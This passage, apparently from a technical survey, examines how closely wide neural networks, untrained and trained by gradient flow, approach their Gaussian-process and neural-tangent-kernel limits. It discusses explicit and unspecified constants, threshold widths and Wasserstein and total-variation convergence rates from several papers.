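K(x, x′) − A_s(x)K(X, x′) − K(x, X)A_t(x′)ᵀ + A_s(x)K(X, X)A_t(x′)ᵀ

In the example with one training point, the covariance between the initial and final outputs at the test point is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a correlation of 0.87. So if a wide network's initial output at the test point is unusually high, its output there after training will usually still be high compared with those of other trained networks.

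## Why a limit theorem bounds no error at a given width

Lee and colleagues bound the gap between a trained network of width n and its linearisation by a multiple of 1/√n. This does not imply that the network is also within about 1/√n of the Gaussian process, because the linearised network is itself only approximately Gaussian at finite width. Mosig García and colleagues therefore describe the convergence to the Gaussian process as qualitative.

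### Three sources of error

Draw the initial outputs f_0 together with a Gaussian process g_0 of covariance K, using any coupling of the two. The variable

G_t(x) = A_t(x)Y + g_0(x) − A_t(x)g_0(X)

then has exactly the limiting distribution, with mean μ_t(x) and variance V_t(x, x). At every width, the difference f_t(x) − G_t(x) is the sum of three terms:

- the linearisation error, f_t(x) − f_t^lin(x);
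- the kernel error, (Â_t(x) − A_t(x))(Y − f_0(X));
- the initial-output error, f_0(x) − g_0(x) − A_t(x)(f_0(X) − g_0(X)).

Only the linearisation error has a rate in the theorem.

The kernel error arises because a finite network trains with Θ̂_0 instead of Θ. In the example with one training point, the limiting weight A_∞ is 0.5. If a finite network has the weight 0.52 and its initial output at the training point is −1, while the label is 1, its kernel error is (0.52 − 0.5) × (1 − (−1)) = 0.04. Lee and colleagues measured a distance of order 1/√n between Θ̂_0 and Θ, as earlier work had predicted, but their proof does not use this rate.

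The initial-output error arises because the untrained network is not exactly Gaussian. With the best coupling, the root mean square of this error is at most √(1 + ‖A_t(x)‖²) times the W2 distance from the joint distribution of the initial outputs at x and the training inputs to its Gaussian limit. In the example, this factor never exceeds √1.25 ≈ 1.12, so training barely amplifies the initial deviation.

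The linearisation error may not be the largest of the three. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits and found that the kernel's movement during training shrank roughly as 1/n, faster than its initial distance from Θ, which shrank as 1/√n. They use this to explain why the linearised network predicts a finite network better with Θ̂_0 than with Θ.

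The bound on the linearisation error also has no numerical value. In the proof, Lee and colleagues use a symbol that leaves out what they call "uninteresting constants". Those constants do not affect the limit, but they determine whether the bound is useful at a width of 1,000. If CR² were 100, for example, the bound would be 3.2 at that width and would fall to 0.1 only at a width of a million. An experiment cannot supply the missing constant. Measuring a gap of 0.05 at width 1,000 would show only that CR² is at least 1.6, so it could still be 100.

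Theorems of this form are still common. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* bounds the linearisation error for a wider class of losses by C(log n)^c/√n with probability 1 − δ, but it gives no values for the constants and requires the width to be "large enough".

### What convergence in distribution allows

Let Z be a standard Gaussian and n the width. As n grows, Z + 1/ln n converges in distribution to Z, and its W2 distance from Z is exactly 1/ln n. At a width of 1,000,000, the distance is still about 0.07. Halving it requires squaring the width, to 10¹², and reducing it to 0.01 requires a width of about 10⁴³.

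Changing the output distribution at any finite number of widths also leaves the limit unchanged. If the trained output were uniformly distributed at every width up to 10¹² and exactly Gaussian beyond that, the convergence theorem would still be true. Nobody expects real networks to behave like this, but ruling it out requires evidence beyond the theorem, such as experiments or a bound with explicit constants.

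### High probability and averages

The bound on the linearisation error holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose that X_n equals Z with probability 1 − 1/n and Z + √n otherwise, with the choice independent of Z. For any δ, the gap between X_n and Z is zero with probability at least 1 − δ once n ≥ 1/δ, a stronger guarantee than the theorem's. X_n also converges in distribution to Z.

Yet the second moment of X_n is 1 + n × (1/n) = 2 at every width, while that of Z is 1. The W2 distance between them is at least the difference between their root mean squares, √2 − 1, so it stays above 0.41, and it tends to 1 as the width grows. At a width of a million, one draw in a million is off by 1,000, and an experiment with 100 networks would almost certainly contain no such draw.

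In this example W1 tends to zero, since it is at most √n × (1/n) = 1/√n. If the jump were n instead of √n, even the mean would stay off by 1. So convergence in distribution does not by itself imply that the average output of an ensemble approaches μ_t(x).

Gradient flow rules out such jumps at the training inputs, because the training error never increases, whatever the width and the initial draw. The outputs there never get further from the labels than they started. Since the initial outputs have bounded moments, the means and variances at the training inputs converge, though still without a rate. This argument does not extend to test inputs, because the training error does not bound the outputs there.

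Gradient-descent steps of finite size can produce very large errors for rare draws of the initial weights. One example is the linearisation of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, σ_w² = 2, no biases and a single training input with first-layer variance 1. Its kernel Θ̂_0 at that input is an average of n independent terms, each of which is zero with probability ½ and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with mean 4. The average has mean 2 and standard deviation √(12/n).

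The theorem allows learning rates below 0.5 here. At η = 0.4, each step multiplies the linearised error by 1 − 0.4Θ̂_0, so the error grows without limit if Θ̂_0 is above 5. This happens with probability 1.3% at a width of 10 and roughly 10⁻¹¹ at a width of 100. Because the probability is positive at every finite width, the squared error averaged over initial draws tends to infinity as the number of steps grows. So no single finite W2 bound can hold for this linearised network at every number of steps, even though training succeeds for nearly every draw.

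That the theorem holds only with high probability is less of a problem for an event such as "the output exceeds 1", because a set of draws with probability δ can change the event's probability by at most δ. But for fixed δ, this error does not shrink with width. With δ = 0.01, the theorem cannot be used to estimate a probability of 0.001. A smaller δ raises R and n* by unspecified amounts.

### The threshold width

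The supplement defines n* as the largest of four numbers. The paper uses K for the gradient constant κ; this K is not the NNGP kernel.

| Term | What it ensures | What the paper provides |
|---|---|---|
| n_0 | The initial error is at most R | Existence |
| n_1 | The gradient bounds hold within distance 3κR/λ_min | Existence |
| n_2 | Θ̂_0 is close enough to Θ | Existence |
| (18κ³R/λ_min²)² | The kernel moves little enough during training | A formula in unspecified constants |

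With κ = R = 1 and λ_min = 0.1, the formula gives 3.24 million. With κ = 2 and R = 10 it gives about 2 × 10¹⁰. (The theorem asks for κ > 1, so the smaller figure is a limiting case.)

Even these values of κ are optimistic for most datasets. κ² must be at least the sum of the kernel's diagonal entries, which is at least Nλ_min. So κ = 1 and λ_min = 0.1 are possible together only with ten or fewer training examples.

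For something more realistic, take 100 mutually perpendicular inputs in the ReLU network above, with labels of 1 or −1. Each diagonal entry of Θ is 2, so κ² has to be about 200 or more. The mean of the squared initial error is also 200, and λ_min is 1.68. The formula then gives at least 6.5 × 10¹⁰, although this dataset is unusually well conditioned. For datasets of this type it grows like (N/λ_min)⁴. (The ReLU is not smooth enough for the theorem, but the estimate of κ uses only the size of the gradients.)

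The other three terms can be worked out. With one hidden layer, the mean squared initial error is Σ_i (K(x_i, x_i) + y_i²) at every width, so Markov's inequality gives a valid R with no minimum width. For the same 100 inputs and δ = 0.1, R is 141, ten times the typical error. Because the formula uses R², this raises the fourth term by a factor of 100.

The kernel term n_2 can also be large. The proof requires every entry of Θ̂_0 to be within λ_min/3 of its limit. If λ_min = 0.1, the width n must exceed about 58,000 for a single diagonal entry with standard deviation √(12/n) to meet this requirement with 98% probability.

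The formula gives a width that is sufficient but not shown to be necessary. Lee and colleagues found close agreement with the Gaussian formulas in tanh networks of width 8,192 trained on 128 examples. The formula is loose partly because it uses one constant κ for both the size of the gradients and how fast they change, and partly because it measures the gradient matrix by the sum of its squared entries. Using the matrix's largest stretching factor instead would lower the estimated width for 100 perpendicular inputs from 6.5 × 10¹⁰ to about 3 × 10⁸.

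A different proof can do much better. For networks with one hidden layer under gradient flow, Mosig García and colleagues show that the training error decays exponentially if

4L‖r_0‖ < λ_min(Θ̂_0)

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradients. If L = κ/√n, this requires n > (4κR/λ_min)². The two cases above then need widths of 1,600 and 640,000, in place of 3.24 million and 2 × 10¹⁰. The condition also applies to an individual network. One can compute ‖r_0‖ and λ_min(Θ̂_0) after drawing the initial parameters, which leaves only L to estimate.

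### A proof with every constant written out

Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives a theorem of this kind with explicit constants and a proof checked by the Lean proof assistant. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and smooth, bounded activations, trained by gradient flow with frozen biases. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared training error is at most ‖Y‖²e^(−λt/2), where λ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected initial kernel.

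Zhu calculated the required widths for tanh networks with δ = 0.01 and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere. The widths are based on the lowest and median eigenvalues, estimated numerically over ten draws of the inputs.

| Training examples | Estimated λ | Width needed for the initial kernel | Width needed for the kernel's movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.048–0.066 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
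| 32 | 0.054–0.086 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

Zhu describes these widths as far larger than that of any network trained in practice. The width required by the condition on the kernel's movement again grows like (N/λ)⁴ when the labels have a fixed typical size.

Writing the proof for a computer also revealed some of the slack in the required width. The step that controls the initial kernel uses a bound on the variance of a sum of random matrices. A sharper variance bound reduced the estimated width this step requires, at a fixed accuracy of 0.3, by a median factor of 45 for 16 examples and 103 for 32. The full theorem does not yet use this improvement, and its required width would hardly change if it did, because limiting the kernel's movement requires a larger width.

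However, an explicit theorem about training does not by itself give an explicit result about Gaussian outputs. Zhu creates the hidden units in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite output weights, so the initial output is exactly zero. This removes the initial-output error, but the infinite-width limit is no longer random, as with the shifted networks of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues.

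### Whether one can add the missing rates

Other papers have since proved rates for the initial outputs and the initial kernel. In principle, the decomposition above lets us add these to the 1/√n for the linearisation error, since the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. But this works only if the rates bound root mean square errors.

The kernel error is hard to bound because it is a product of two dependent factors. Suppose that, with probability 1/n², the weight error Â_t(x) − A_t(x) is √n and the training error Y − f_0(X) is n, and that otherwise they are 0 and 1, respectively. The weight error then has a root mean square of 1/√n, and the training error has one of about 1.4. If the two were independent, their product would have a root mean square of about 1.4/√n, but because they are large together, the product's root mean square is √n.

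Bounds on fourth moments solve this problem, because the root mean square of a product is at most the product of the fourth roots of the factors' fourth moments. For one hidden layer with bounded φ and φ′, Mosig García and colleagues bound every moment of Θ̂_0 − Θ. They also bound the joint distance of the kernel and initial outputs from their limits by a multiple of 1/√n. The reply therefore still holds under dependence, but it requires stronger estimates.

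The contribution of the exceptional draws to the mean squared linearisation error is harder to bound. It is at most √δ times the square root of the error's fourth moment. This bound is of order 1/n if δ falls like 1/n² and the fourth moment stays bounded. Lee and colleagues fix δ before choosing the width and prove no moment bound for the exceptional draws. Mosig García and colleagues control these draws with a separate argument, which adds a term to their bound that grows with training time t like t⁸.

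R can stay small even when δ falls with the width. For a single Gaussian initial output with standard deviation 1, δ = 1/n² requires R to be roughly √(4 ln n), which is 7.4 at a width of a million. But one also needs to know how fast the probabilities of bad gradients and bad initial kernels fall, and the theorem does not give these rates.

Finally, adding rates means adding their constants, which depend on the problem:

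- The smallest eigenvalue matters because the trained output involves an inverse kernel. An error of 0.03 in an eigenvalue of 0.1 can change its inverse from 10 to 14.3. The same error in an eigenvalue of 1 changes the inverse by only about 3%.
- Depth matters because the proof multiplies worst cases. With σ_w² = 2, its stretching factor of 3σ_w for each square weight matrix is 4.24, and ten such matrices give a factor of 1.9 million.
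- The number of inputs matters even before training. In a case that Wiederhold and colleagues work out fully, networks with one hidden layer and a polynomial activation, their W2 bound for the outputs at N inputs grows like √(N/n). It is therefore informative only when the network is much wider than the number of inputs.

The reply describes a valid way to prove a quantitative theorem, but it doesn't justify adding "order 1/√n" to the 2019 theorem, and it gives even less reason to treat 1/√n as the size of the error.

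### What a usable bound has to specify

To decide whether a network of width 2,000 is close enough to its Gaussian limit, one needs an inequality that gives a number. It has to specify:

- the distance it bounds, since a small W1 does not guarantee a small W2 or an accurate variance;
- the limiting process, including whether its formulas use Θ or the random kernel Θ̂_0 of a particular network;
- the test inputs it covers, whether one, a finite list or a whole region;
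- the training times it covers, and how the error grows with time;
- the widths at which it holds, with a value for any threshold;
- how it treats exceptional draws, either by including them in an average or by giving their probability at each width;
- every constant, as a function of things one can compute, such as the depth, the activation, the inputs, the labels and λ_min.

A theorem can give a convergence rate without giving a numerical error bound at any particular width. Agazzi and colleagues prove error bounds of order 1/√n for untrained networks of many architectures and present them as a quantitative counterpart to an earlier limit theorem. The constant in these bounds depends on the inputs, the activations and the order of the Wasserstein distance, but they do not specify how. Their theorem therefore shows that the bound halves when the width quadruples, but not how large it is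 at either width.

*Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) does specify the dependence for an untrained network's output at a single input. Its W1 bound contains the fourth moments of the weights and of the last hidden layer's activations, the variance of the limiting Gaussian, and a further term for the randomness that earlier layers pass on. These results compare as follows:

| Result | Quantity it bounds | Constant | Exceptional draws |
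|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Distance from the linearised network, during training | Unspecified | Excluded, with fixed probability δ |
| Zhu | Training error, with zero initial output | Explicit | Excluded, with an explicit width for each δ |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Distance from Gaussian, untrained | Unspecified | Included |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | Distance from Gaussian, untrained, one hidden layer | Explicit | Included |
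| *Wide neural networks with general weights* | Distance from Gaussian, untrained, one input | Explicit dependence on the network's settings | Included |

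## Error bounds for untrained networks

The initial-output error is much better understood theoretically than the kernel error or the linearisation error. All the results below concern untrained networks. They are not enough to bound the error after training, because a trained output also depends on the random tangent kernel, but Mosig García and colleagues use one of them in their bound for trained networks.

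### Comparing two covariances

Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*, gave the first W2 bound for deep networks at a finite set of inputs. Their argument uses the fact that the outputs are exactly Gaussian when the hidden layers are fixed.

Take m inputs, and let K and K̂ stand for the m × m matrices of kernel values at those inputs. Draw a vector Z of m independent standard Gaussians, and use the same Z twice. Then √K̂ Z has the distribution of the network's outputs and √K Z has the limiting distribution, where √K is the matrix square root. This is a coupling, so

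W2² ≤ E‖√K̂ − √K‖²

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The problem is now to compare two covariances. For a single input they are numbers, and

|√K̂ − √K| = |K̂ − K| / (√K̂ + √K) ≤ |K̂ − K| / √K

For several inputs the same inequality holds with √λ_K in the denominator, where λ_K is the smallest positive eigenvalue of K. With one hidden layer, K̂ is an average of n independent terms with expectation K, so the mean of ‖K̂ − K‖² is exactly proportional to 1/n. This gives

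W2 ≤ C/√n, with C² = E‖σ_w² φ(h)φ(h)ᵀ − K‖² / λ_K

where h is the vector of one hidden unit's sums at the m inputs. (An output bias adds the same random number to both sides of the coupling and cancels, so K here leaves it out.) Wiederhold and colleagues state the result in this form. They also show that the activation and its derivative may grow like a polynomial, whereas Basteri and Trevisan assume a Lipschitz activation.

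In a deeper network the hidden sums are only approximately Gaussian, and the mean of K̂ is no longer exactly K. Basteri and Trevisan therefore use induction on the layers. If one layer is coupled with its Gaussian limit, a Lipschitz activation multiplies the error by at most a constant as it passes to the next layer. The rest of the argument concerns independent Gaussian units, as before. Each hidden layer adds an error term of order one over the square root of its width, so the rate is still n^(−1/2) if all the widths are n.

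### The constant for one ReLU layer

The constant C is easy to work out for one ReLU layer and one input. Suppose the hidden sums have variance 1 and the output weights have σ_w² = 1 (earlier examples used 2). Each unit then contributes φ(h)², which has mean 1/2 and mean square 3/2. So K = 0.5, the variance of one term is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, and

C = √(1.25/0.5) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

At a width of 1,000, W2 is at most 0.05, which is about 7% of the output's standard deviation of 0.71.

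Even so, the bound is very loose. The fourth moment of the output is 3E[K̂²] = 3K²(1 + 5/n), compared with 3K² for a Gaussian with the same variance. For large n, this slight excess in the tails is the main difference between the two distributions. Pairing their quantiles gives W2 ≈ 1.08/n, or 0.0011 at a width of 1,000, which is 46 times smaller than the bound. The bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 only with 25,000 or more units, but about 110 are enough.

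Replacing √K̂ + √K with √K loses a factor of 2. The rest of the gap comes from the coupling, which adds up the squared effect of every fluctuation in K̂, even though the effects of draws with K̂ above and below K mostly cancel in the output distribution.

### Why the error can fall like 1/n

The same cancellation occurs for any bounded function g of the outputs, provided that K is invertible. The average of g over a Gaussian with covariance K̂ is then a smooth function of K̂ near K. In the expansion of this function around K, the first-order term is linear in K̂ − K, so its expectation is zero for a network with one hidden layer. The second-order term is of order ‖K̂ − K‖², and its expectation is of order 1/n.

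Invertibility matters because a Gaussian with a singular covariance lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a small change in the covariance can move it out of that subspace. In one dimension, if K = 0 and K̂ = 0.0001, the output has standard deviation 0.01, so the error is the square root of the change in covariance.

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, prove a bound with this structure:

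W2 ≤ C_3 ‖E[K̂] − K‖ + C_4 (E‖K̂ − K‖⁸)^(1/4)

The first term is zero for networks with one hidden layer and of order 1/n for deeper networks. Since ‖K̂ − K‖ is typically of order 1/√n, its eighth moment is of order 1/n⁴, and the second term is also of order 1/n. The constants are explicit and depend on K and the number of inputs.

Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights Are Very Close to Gaussian*, had already proved the rate 1/n for Wasserstein distances of every order, including W2, when the limiting covariance is invertible at every layer. Without that condition, the same theorem gives n^(−1/2). The faster rate was surprising given the central limit theorem, although Basteri and Trevisan had seen signs of it in simulations. Trevisan does not track the constants, so at a particular width the slower bound with C = 1.58 can be more useful.

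Celli and Peccati remark that K need not be invertible if E[K̂] = K, as holds with one hidden layer. The outputs then always lie in the subspace that the limiting Gaussian occupies, and the theorem applies there. For deeper networks, Trevisan leaves open whether the rate 1/n needs invertible covariances.

### Bounds on probabilities

A small Wasserstein distance means typical outputs are close, but one may instead want the probability of an event, such as an output above 1. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The convex distance is the same quantity restricted to convex sets.

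In *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Favaro, Hanin and colleagues bound the total variation distance and W1 by order 1/n for a deep network at a single input. Matching lower bounds show that no faster rate is possible in general. For several inputs and a non-degenerate K, they prove a bound of order n^(−1/2) in the convex distance. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023), by Apollonio and colleagues, gives the same rate in the convex distance and W1 and allows some activations that are not Lipschitz. The theorem of Celli and Peccati improves on both papers when K is invertible, because it also bounds the total variation distance by order 1/n at any finite list of inputs.

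In the ReLU example, the total variation distance is about 0.88/n for large n. At a width of 1,000, the Gaussian formula's error in the probability of any event is therefore at most about 0.0009. But the relative error can be large for rare events. At this width, an output more than five standard deviations above zero is about 40% more likely in the network than in its Gaussian limit.

Trevisan also uses these rates to bound the distance between two Bayesian posteriors, one from exact inference over a finite network's weights and the other from the Gaussian process with kernel K. The distance in W1 is again of order 1/n in the non-degenerate case. Celli and Peccati extend this result to total variation. These bounds involve labels, but they apply to exact conditioning, which generally gives a different distribution from gradient descent.

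### How the bound grows with the number of inputs

The constant C depends on the list of inputs through both its numerator and its denominator, √λ_K. The numerator grows at most in proportion to m, because it sums over the m² entries of a matrix. The denominator is harder to control, because adding an input can make λ_K arbitrarily small.

Suppose the ReLU network receives 100 mutually perpendicular inputs, again with hidden sums of variance 1. Then K has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.16 elsewhere, λ_K is 0.34, and C is 83. At a width of 1,000, the bound on the whole vector of outputs is 2.6. Dividing by √100 gives a bound of 0.26 on the root-mean-square error per input, compared with 0.05 for a single input. Reducing this to 0.05 would take a width of about 28,000. For inputs of this kind, C grows in proportion to m.

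The bound is worse for inputs that are close together. Two inputs at an angle of 1° have λ_K = 0.000076, so C is about 257 and the bound at a width of 1,000 is 8.1. This bound is useless because drawing the network and the Gaussian independently gives a distance of only 1.4. Yet the two outputs are almost equal, so approximating both should be hardly more difficult than approximating one.

The Powers–Størmer inequality gives another bound, which does not depend on the small eigenvalue. It bounds ‖√K̂ − √K‖² by the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of K̂ − K, which is at most √m ‖K̂ − K‖. For the two close inputs, this gives W2 ≤ 0.32 at the same width. The bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), but it no longer depends on the angle between the inputs.

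Wiederhold and colleagues prove slower √m growth for polynomial activations. Their result requires λ_K to be at least a fixed multiple of m, which forces the rank of K to stay bounded as m grows. Polynomial activations satisfy the condition on λ_K on regular grids, but it fails for every activation whose kernel K is strictly positive definite.

### Bounds for the whole function

Bounding the error at finitely many inputs does not bound it between them, as the example of a narrow spike at a random position showed. Adding more inputs does not close the gaps, because at a fixed width the constant grows with each addition and the bound becomes useless before the inputs fill the region.

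A functional bound compares the network and its limit as whole random functions. *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* (2021), by Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm, proved early results of this kind for one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere. Klukowski improved the rate for polynomial activations in 2022, and Balasubramanian, Ross and two colleagues covered deep networks with Lipschitz activations in 2023. Wiederhold and colleagues compare these results with their own and with that of Favaro and colleagues:

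| Source | Hidden layers | Inputs | Activation | Distance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and colleagues | One | Sphere | Polynomial | W1, largest difference | n^(−1/6), or n^(−1/2) for a single power |
| Klukowski | One | Sphere | Polynomial | W2, mean-square difference | n^(−1/2) |
| Balasubramanian, Ross and colleagues | Any number | Sphere | Lipschitz | W1, largest difference | Almost n^(−1/(8d−2)) with one hidden layer |
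| Favaro and colleagues | Any number | Ball | Smooth | W2, including derivatives | n^(−1/8) |
| Wiederhold and colleagues | One | Any closed and bounded set | Polynomial | W2, largest difference | n^(−1/2) |

Halving a bound of order n^(−1/8) requires a network 256 times wider, compared with four times wider for a bound of order n^(−1/2). For Lipschitz activations, the rate depends on the input dimension d. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, d is 784 and the exponent is about 1/6,270, so making the network ten times wider reduces the bound by only 0.04%.

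Wiederhold and colleagues start from the finite-input bound and measure the error per input, which removes the factor √m. They can then refine a grid of inputs indefinitely at a fixed width, and in the limit the average over the grid becomes an average over the whole region. A polynomial cannot be very large at one point and small on average, so bounding the average also bounds the largest difference. This last step multiplies the constant by (r + 1)^d, where r is the degree of the activation and d is the number of input coordinates. For a cubic activation and ten coordinates, the factor is over a million.

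They leave open whether n^(−1/2) is the best rate for their setting, since the known lower bound is of order 1/n. The theorem of Celli and Peccati implies that the best rate is 1/n. With a polynomial activation, the output is a polynomial in x with a fixed number of random coefficients, however wide the network is. Given the hidden layer, these coefficients are Gaussian, and their expected covariance equals the limiting covariance. The theorem then shows that the coefficients are within order 1/n of their Gaussian limit in W2. On a bounded region, the largest difference between two such polynomials is at most a constant times the distance between their coefficients, so the whole function also converges at the rate 1/n.

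This argument does not apply to ReLU or tanh networks, because no fixed number of coefficients can describe their outputs. Wiederhold and colleagues outline an extension to such activations, but its rate would be slower than n^(−1/2) and would worsen as the input dimension grows.

### Weights that are not Gaussian

Many networks start from uniformly distributed weights, and networks with low-precision weights may start from only two values. The outputs are then not Gaussian even with the hidden layers fixed, because they are sums of n independent non-Gaussian terms. Approximating these sums as Gaussian by the central limit theorem adds another error. Three papers from 2026 bound the total error under different assumptions.

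*Wide neural networks with general weights*, by Celli, assumes independent weights with a common distribution, Gaussian biases and a Lipschitz activation. At a single input, the error in W1 is of order n^(−1/2). For several inputs, the error in the convex distance is of the same order under extra non-degeneracy conditions. With L hidden layers, the weights need a finite moment of order 5·2^(L+1), which is the 20th moment for one hidden layer and the 80th for three. Uniform weights meet this condition for every L.

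Celli writes out every constant, but they are very large. With one hidden layer, the W1 bound contains a factor of 7·2²⁰ and another of at least (4√10)¹². Their product exceeds 10²⁰, not counting the factor that depends on the input. The corresponding constant for the Gaussian ReLU layer was 1.58.

Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, need no condition on K, so close or repeated inputs cause no difficulty. They first bound a weaker distance, which compares only averages of smooth functions, and then convert the result to a bound in W1. This conversion worsens the rate at every layer. If all moments of the weights are finite, the rate is almost n^(−1/6) with one hidden layer, n^(−1/36) with two and n^(−1/216) with three. Halving the three-layer bound would require multiplying the width by about 10⁶⁵. They presume that the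 best rate is n^(−1/2), but note that it may require further assumptions.

*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026) uses the Lindeberg exchange principle to bound the error in W2. The proof replaces the non-Gaussian weights with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance, one group at a time, and bounds the change at each replacement. Only third-order terms contribute because the first two moments match. The result covers a single input, with a Gaussian first layer and a bounded, smooth activation.

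The theorem as printed gives a rate of n^(−1/8), but its proof supports the n^(−1/4) rate stated in the introduction. The paper assumes finite third moments, but one step of the proof also uses fourth moments. With Gaussian biases, which smooth the distribution at every layer, the rate improves to n^(−1/2) in W1 and total variation distance.

Giovagnini and colleagues also simulated networks with three hidden layers and widths from 16 to 8,192, and found that the distances fell as the width grew. But they increased the number of samples in proportion to the width, so the sampling error itself fell like n^(−1/2). The simulations are therefore weak evidence about the rate.

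The distribution of the weights does matter, however. The input dimension d stays fixed, so the first layer's sums do not become Gaussian as the width grows. If the first-layer weights are uniform instead of Gaussian, the output still tends to a Gaussian, but generally with a different kernel K.

### Depth that grows with width

The bounds so far treat the depth L as fixed. Because Celli's constants are explicit, one can also let L grow with n. The bound still tends to zero if L is at most a little below (½ log₂ n)^(1/3). This allows two hidden layers at a width of a million, while three require a width above 10¹⁶.

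The restriction comes from the generality of the proof. For Gaussian weights and a ReLU activation with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, Celli obtains a bound of order √(L/n) at a single input. This bound tends to zero whenever L/n does, so the depth L can grow almost in proportion to the width n. This agrees with the earlier exact calculation for such networks, where the outputs stayed far from Gaussian when L = n.

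### Networks that reuse their weights

A recurrent network multiplies its hidden state by the same weight matrix at every step of a sequence. The layer-by-layer argument fails for such a network because the weights are not independent of the hidden state that earlier steps produced.

Agazzi and colleagues treat these networks as tensor programs, which are lists of instructions that each either multiply a vector by a weight matrix or apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate. The same matrix may appear in many instructions. In the infinite-width version of the program, products with different matrices are independent, while products Wh and Wh′ with the same matrix have a covariance given by the limiting average of h_i h′_i over the coordinates.

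The proof follows the program line by line. If the program has already computed Wh′ and next computes Wh, the proof splits h into a multiple of h′ and a remainder perpendicular to h′. The first part contributes a multiple of the known vector Wh′, and only the remainder produces new Gaussian noise. So given the earlier lines, Wh is still Gaussian, but its mean is no longer zero. Its mean and covariance depend on inner products such as h·h′, which are close to their limits when the network is wide. Agazzi and colleagues then use the same Gaussian noise in the finite and infinite versions, as in the coupling of Basteri and Trevisan.

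The resulting error is of order n^(−1/2) in every Wasserstein distance, for all lines of the program jointly. The theorem requires Gaussian weights and Lipschitz nonlinear functions. The program and its inputs stay fixed as the width n grows, so the theorem does not cover sequences whose length increases with n. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, need an extra type of instruction, which the paper includes in a restricted form.

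The two basic instructions can compute a network's output but not its gradients, because backpropagation also multiplies by the transposes of the weight matrices, which these programs do not allow. The theorem therefore gives no rate for the tangent kernel and does not cover even one step of gradient descent.

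## An explicit rate during training for networks with one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer, Mosig García and colleagues bound the linearisation, kernel and initial-output errors together. Their theorem bounds the W2 distance between the trained output at a test input and its Gaussian limit, and it covers the rare bad initialisations that Lee and colleagues exclude. NeurIPS published the paper as Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2025), *Quantitative convergence of trained neural networks to Gaussian processes*. The theorem below is from the latest preprint.

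### The statement

The network has n hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x/√d)

Gradient flow trains both layers on the summed squared error with η = 1. In a run with finite steps, t is the learning rate times the number of steps. There are four conditions:

- All the weights start as independent standard Gaussians.
- The matrix Θ(X, X) is positive definite, with smallest eigenvalue λ_min.
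- The activation φ and its derivative φ′ are bounded and Lipschitz.
- For some fixed r ≥ 5, the width satisfies

(4‖X‖(√5 B + ‖Y‖)/√(nd)) (2B′ + B″‖X‖√(r ln n/d)) < λ_min

Here B and B′ are the largest absolute values of φ and φ′, B″ is the Lipschitz constant of φ′, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of all the training inputs.

Tanh and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), meet the condition on φ. The ReLU does not, and neither does the softplus, which is unbounded, though Lee and colleagues allow it. The inequality holds for every large enough n. For a sigmoid network with the single training input 1, the label 1 and r = 5, it holds for widths of about 1,700 and above.

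Under these conditions, each test input x has constants a_1 and a_2, independent of n, d and t, such that

W2²(f_t(x), G_t(x)) ≤ r [ a_1 ln n/(λ_min³ n d) + a_2 d (1 + t⁸)/(λ_min^r n^(r/4)) ]

where G_t(x) is Gaussian with mean μ_t(x) and variance V_t(x, x). Since r/4 is greater than 1, the t⁸ term shrinks faster than the ln n term at any fixed time. W2 is then at most of order √(ln n/n), which is only slightly worse than 1/√n.

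The exponent r can be chosen freely. Apart from its effect on the constants, raising r by 1 multiplies the t⁸ term by 1/(λ_min n^(1/4)). This shrinks the term only if n is greater than 1/λ_min⁴, which is 10,000 for λ_min = 0.1 and 100 million for λ_min = 0.01.

The factor 1/d in the ln n term does not mean that the approximation improves with the input dimension. The constant a_1 is independent of d only if the inputs keep a fixed length as d grows. In that case, the sums w_j·x/√d shrink towards zero, and the network's outputs at different inputs become nearly equal. With two or more training inputs, λ_min then falls at least as fast as 1/d, so the ln n term grows at least like d². If each coordinate keeps its size instead, the factor ‖X‖² in a_1 grows in proportion to d and cancels the 1/d. For the same reasons, a large d does not help satisfy the width condition, although the paper remarks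 that it does.

### A bound for a single draw

The proof uses the linearised network f_t^lin as an intermediate. By the triangle inequality, the W2 distance from f_t(x) to G_t(x) is at most the distance from f_t(x) to f_t^lin(x) plus the distance from f_t^lin(x) to G_t(x).

To compare the network with its linearisation, Mosig García and colleagues adapt Theorem 5.1 of Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, which applies to any model with smooth enough gradients. Let σ_min and σ_max be the smallest and largest singular values of the gradient matrix J at initialisation, so that σ_min² is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ̂_0. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of J as a function of the parameters, and r_t the vector of training errors. If

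4L‖r_0‖ < σ_min²

then the following bounds hold at all times:

- ‖r_t‖² ≤ ‖r_0‖² e^(−σ_min² t/2)
- ‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ 2‖r_0‖/σ_min
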